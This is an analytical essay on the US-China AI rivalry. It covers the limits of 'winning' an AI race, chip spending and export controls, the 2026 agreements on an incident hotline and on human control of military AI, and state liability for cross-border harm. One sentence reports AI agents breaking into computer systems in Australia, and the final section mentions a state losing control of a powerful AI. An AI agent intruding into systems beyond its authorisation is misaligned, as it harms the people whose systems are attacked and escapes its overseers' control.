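Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that the AI race has no finish line. The space race ended when someone stood on the Moon, but a country that builds a better AI system still has a competitor working on the next one. They think a country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission. They argue that anyone who means this by "winning" should say so openly.

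They also argue that a country that speeds up its own research helps its rival. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 within four months, although OpenAI had revealed little about the model. Spies can steal what companies do not publish. If knowledge spreads this easily, an American breakthrough also brings a Chinese one closer.

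Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have kept their leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and skills that engineers learn on the job, which are much harder to copy than an idea. These exceptions are important for AI because training a frontier model requires the chips that those machines print. An American lead in chips may therefore last years, even if a lead in ideas lasts only months.

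A country's lead, like a company's, might last if its AI can improve itself. Arbel and Tokson argue that this would happen only if the improvement were exponential, and they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity instead. Suppose, for example, that an AI's capability is proportional to the time since it began to improve itself, and that the leader's AI began two months before the rival's. When the rival's AI has been improving for two months, the leader's has been improving for four and is twice as capable. When the rival's has been improving for 20 months, the leader's is only 1.1 times as capable. If both improved exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their capabilities would stay the same.

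Even a shrinking lead might be large enough, for a few months, to let a country do something permanent. The main obstacle is its rivals' nuclear weapons. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The attacker could never rehearse the attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect them from networks. If he is right, the leader in AI could become much richer and stronger without being able to dictate terms to the other side.

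But Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that a state might attack because it wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain the power to disarm it. Contributors disagree about whether speed makes this more likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the most dangerous time, so a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that rivalry is already leading companies to cut corners. A fast, open race might have the benefits Kreps describes, but racing states have strong reasons to keep secrets, as the missile gap and the Moon rocket show.

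### What China appears to want

In a 2025 article in The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that China was not racing towards AGI. They found no sign of a Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project. They wrote that most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that China's leaders had not made it a national goal. The leaders wanted companies to adopt AI widely, so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports.

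Official documents mostly support them. China's 2017 AI plan set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. But Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the more recent AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says China will explore ways of developing general AI, which is a modest commitment for a country supposedly in a race. These documents show what officials want the public and lower levels of government to work on. They can't rule out a secret project, as the Soviet Moon programme showed, though one that needed enormous data centres would be harder to hide than a biological weapons laboratory.

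Spending is harder to disguise, and American companies appear to be spending far more than Chinese ones. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI, but this leaves out the largest Chinese spenders, which are established technology companies. In early 2025 Alibaba pledged about $53 billion over three years for AI and cloud computing, or about $18 billion a year, and later said that it would spend more. The American companies Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned total capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, an average of $181 billion each, according to a count by the *Financial Times*. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15 percent.

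It is hard to tell whether Chinese laboratories are uninterested in racing or short of chips. American export controls have kept the best chips out of China since 2022. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power when they have less of it and less money. That reasoning could change if they had more chips.

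The United States relaxed its controls and agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. But Graylin reports in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying it. Remarks by the US commerce secretary suggested that none had been sold by the spring of 2026. A government desperate to reach AGI first would probably have taken the chips, while one that expected a long contest might refuse them to create customers for its own chip industry.

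Chinese companies seem keener than their government. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department required licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them in data centres there. Companies would have little reason to use American chips abroad if they had all they wanted at home. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have also said they are pursuing AGI.

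The American government has not always raced towards AGI either. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, took winning to mean that the world would run on American technology. Rendall and colleagues add that a government determined to reach AGI first would be unlikely to keep loosening its chip controls. President Trump now talks about superintelligence constantly, but mostly uses the word as another name for AI.

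The race to build AGI is therefore mainly between American companies, with Chinese companies close behind in models and far behind in computing power. The two governments compete more directly over whose chips and models the rest of the world will use. Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, thinks China chose the better contest. He compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. He argues that America is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself while China collects hares. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because a country might be able to build superintelligence without its rival's help. But he is right that competition for customers does not require anyone to build the most dangerous systems first.

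### Could talk of a race create one?

Transformer traces the idea of an AI race with China to the American reaction to China's 2017 plan. It cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials that year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that rules on technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Schmidt called for much more military spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls the following year, partly because some officials believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an irreversible advantage.

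People with different aims used the same argument. Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited Chinese competition to support tighter controls on chips, whereas Nvidia argued that America would win by selling its technology to the world. Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, claimed it would let China take the lead. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024 but gave other reasons. In its advice on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

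This story could be true even though companies had an obvious interest in it. Missile makers also profited from fear of the Soviet Union, which really did build thousands of missiles. The critics are not fully independent of one another. The Transformer article's author wrote a longer paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work for much of their account. Transformer also discloses that its main funder supported some of the organisations that promoted chip controls.

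The claim that talk of a race creates the race depends on several causal steps, and the evidence for them varies. Arbel and Tokson describe a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive measures look like aggression to the other and lead it to respond. The first step, in which American fear shapes American policy, is well documented. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked an order that had required AI companies to report on safety. Arbel and Tokson also quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who said that the military must accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". His statement directly expresses a willingness to trade safety for speed, but it concerns military systems and does not show which tests, if any, the military dropped.

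Graylin argues that American export controls made China build its own chip industry faster. That is plausible, but China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, before the controls began. There is also some evidence that American policy affected safety debates in China, though it is one person's remark, reported second-hand. A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said that the opening line of the US AI Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards.

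There is no public sign yet of the last link, a Chinese decision to race for superintelligence because the United States is doing so. Rendall and colleagues present it as a danger. The Moon race is a precedent, which the Soviet government joined three years after the Americans announced it. American beliefs about China's aims could therefore become accurate in a few years even if they are wrong today.

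### The agreements of 2026

In September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed at the White House to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" and claimed that both leaders had agreed to use that term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording, but it kept calling the technology artificial intelligence.

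The announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what each side would have to reveal, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents did in Australia. To pass on warnings of such incidents, both governments would first need laws requiring their own companies to report them.

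In a speech on 10 or 11 November, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a wider agenda. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Nuclear history suggests that this will be hard. One study in Hatz's review found that the United States could share complex nuclear safety technology only with countries it trusted, because the details reveal how its own systems work. Likewise, a good test for a dangerous AI ability can show a rival how to develop it.

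Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its new chip restrictions. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI act on its own in major military operations. This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chinese state media gave a vaguer account, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Neither account includes a way for each country to check the other's compliance, which would be hard because a drone looks the same from outside whether a person or a program chooses its target.

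At the same gathering in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States led the world in superintelligence and would not allow any global regulation that might restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. The agreements are consistent with that position because neither country has accepted a limit on how fast it develops AI. A warning about an accident might stop one side from mistaking it for an attack. But firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models could pace only if each could soon tell whether the other was doing so, and neither country could learn from a channel for incidents how fast its rival was developing AI.

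A common rule would also face a problem that arose in early efforts to control nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States offered to hand its nuclear weapons to an international agency once a system of control was in place. This proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed, and one work in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The two countries did agree in the 1960s to limit the spread of nuclear weapons to other states, after each had become able to destroy the other. If the comparison holds, China is unlikely to accept AI limits that would keep it in second place, and the United States has little interest in a rule that lets China catch up.

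### Why no state has to pay

An American harmed by an American company can sue it, but a country harmed by another country usually has no court that will hear its claim. National courts generally refuse to hear claims against foreign governments, under a rule called sovereign immunity. There are exceptions, but a plaintiff who wins may still not be paid. In 2025 an American judge ordered China to pay the state of Missouri about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic, and China rejected the judgment.

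The International Court of Justice can decide disputes between states only if they have accepted its authority. Enforcement is up to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States owed Nicaragua compensation for supporting rebels and mining its harbours. The United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply, and never paid.

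States have occasionally paid for damage abroad when a treaty already made them liable. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. A 1972 treaty makes states liable for damage their space objects cause on the ground, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million Canadian dollars, half of what Canada had asked. The Soviet Union had accepted no such liability for nuclear power stations, and it paid other countries nothing after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 and contaminated farmland across Europe.

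No similar treaty covers AI, and one would be harder to apply. Canada could pick up pieces of the satellite, but a country whose hospitals fail after a cyberattack may not know whose AI was responsible. Private companies also develop most AI, and international law usually holds a state responsible for a company's actions only if the state directed them or failed in some duty of its own. The space treaty makes states liable for private launches too. An AI treaty could do the same for private AI development, which would give each government a financial reason to supervise its companies.

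For now, a powerful state's main remedy for another state's reckless AI project is to retaliate. The threat of sabotage described in *Superintelligence Strategy* would make such a project more expensive, which is a crude way to make a state take account of the danger it creates. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could stop a determined programme, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. Most countries could not make such a threat.

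A state that loses control of a powerful AI would probably suffer along with everyone else, so it has some reason to be careful, but far less than the danger would justify. About 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States and 17 percent in China. Even if each government cared fully about its own citizens, it would ignore most of the people it put at risk, and about four-fifths of humanity lives in neither country. China says that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That would give those other countries some say, but Trump rejected that kind of global control in Shenzhen.
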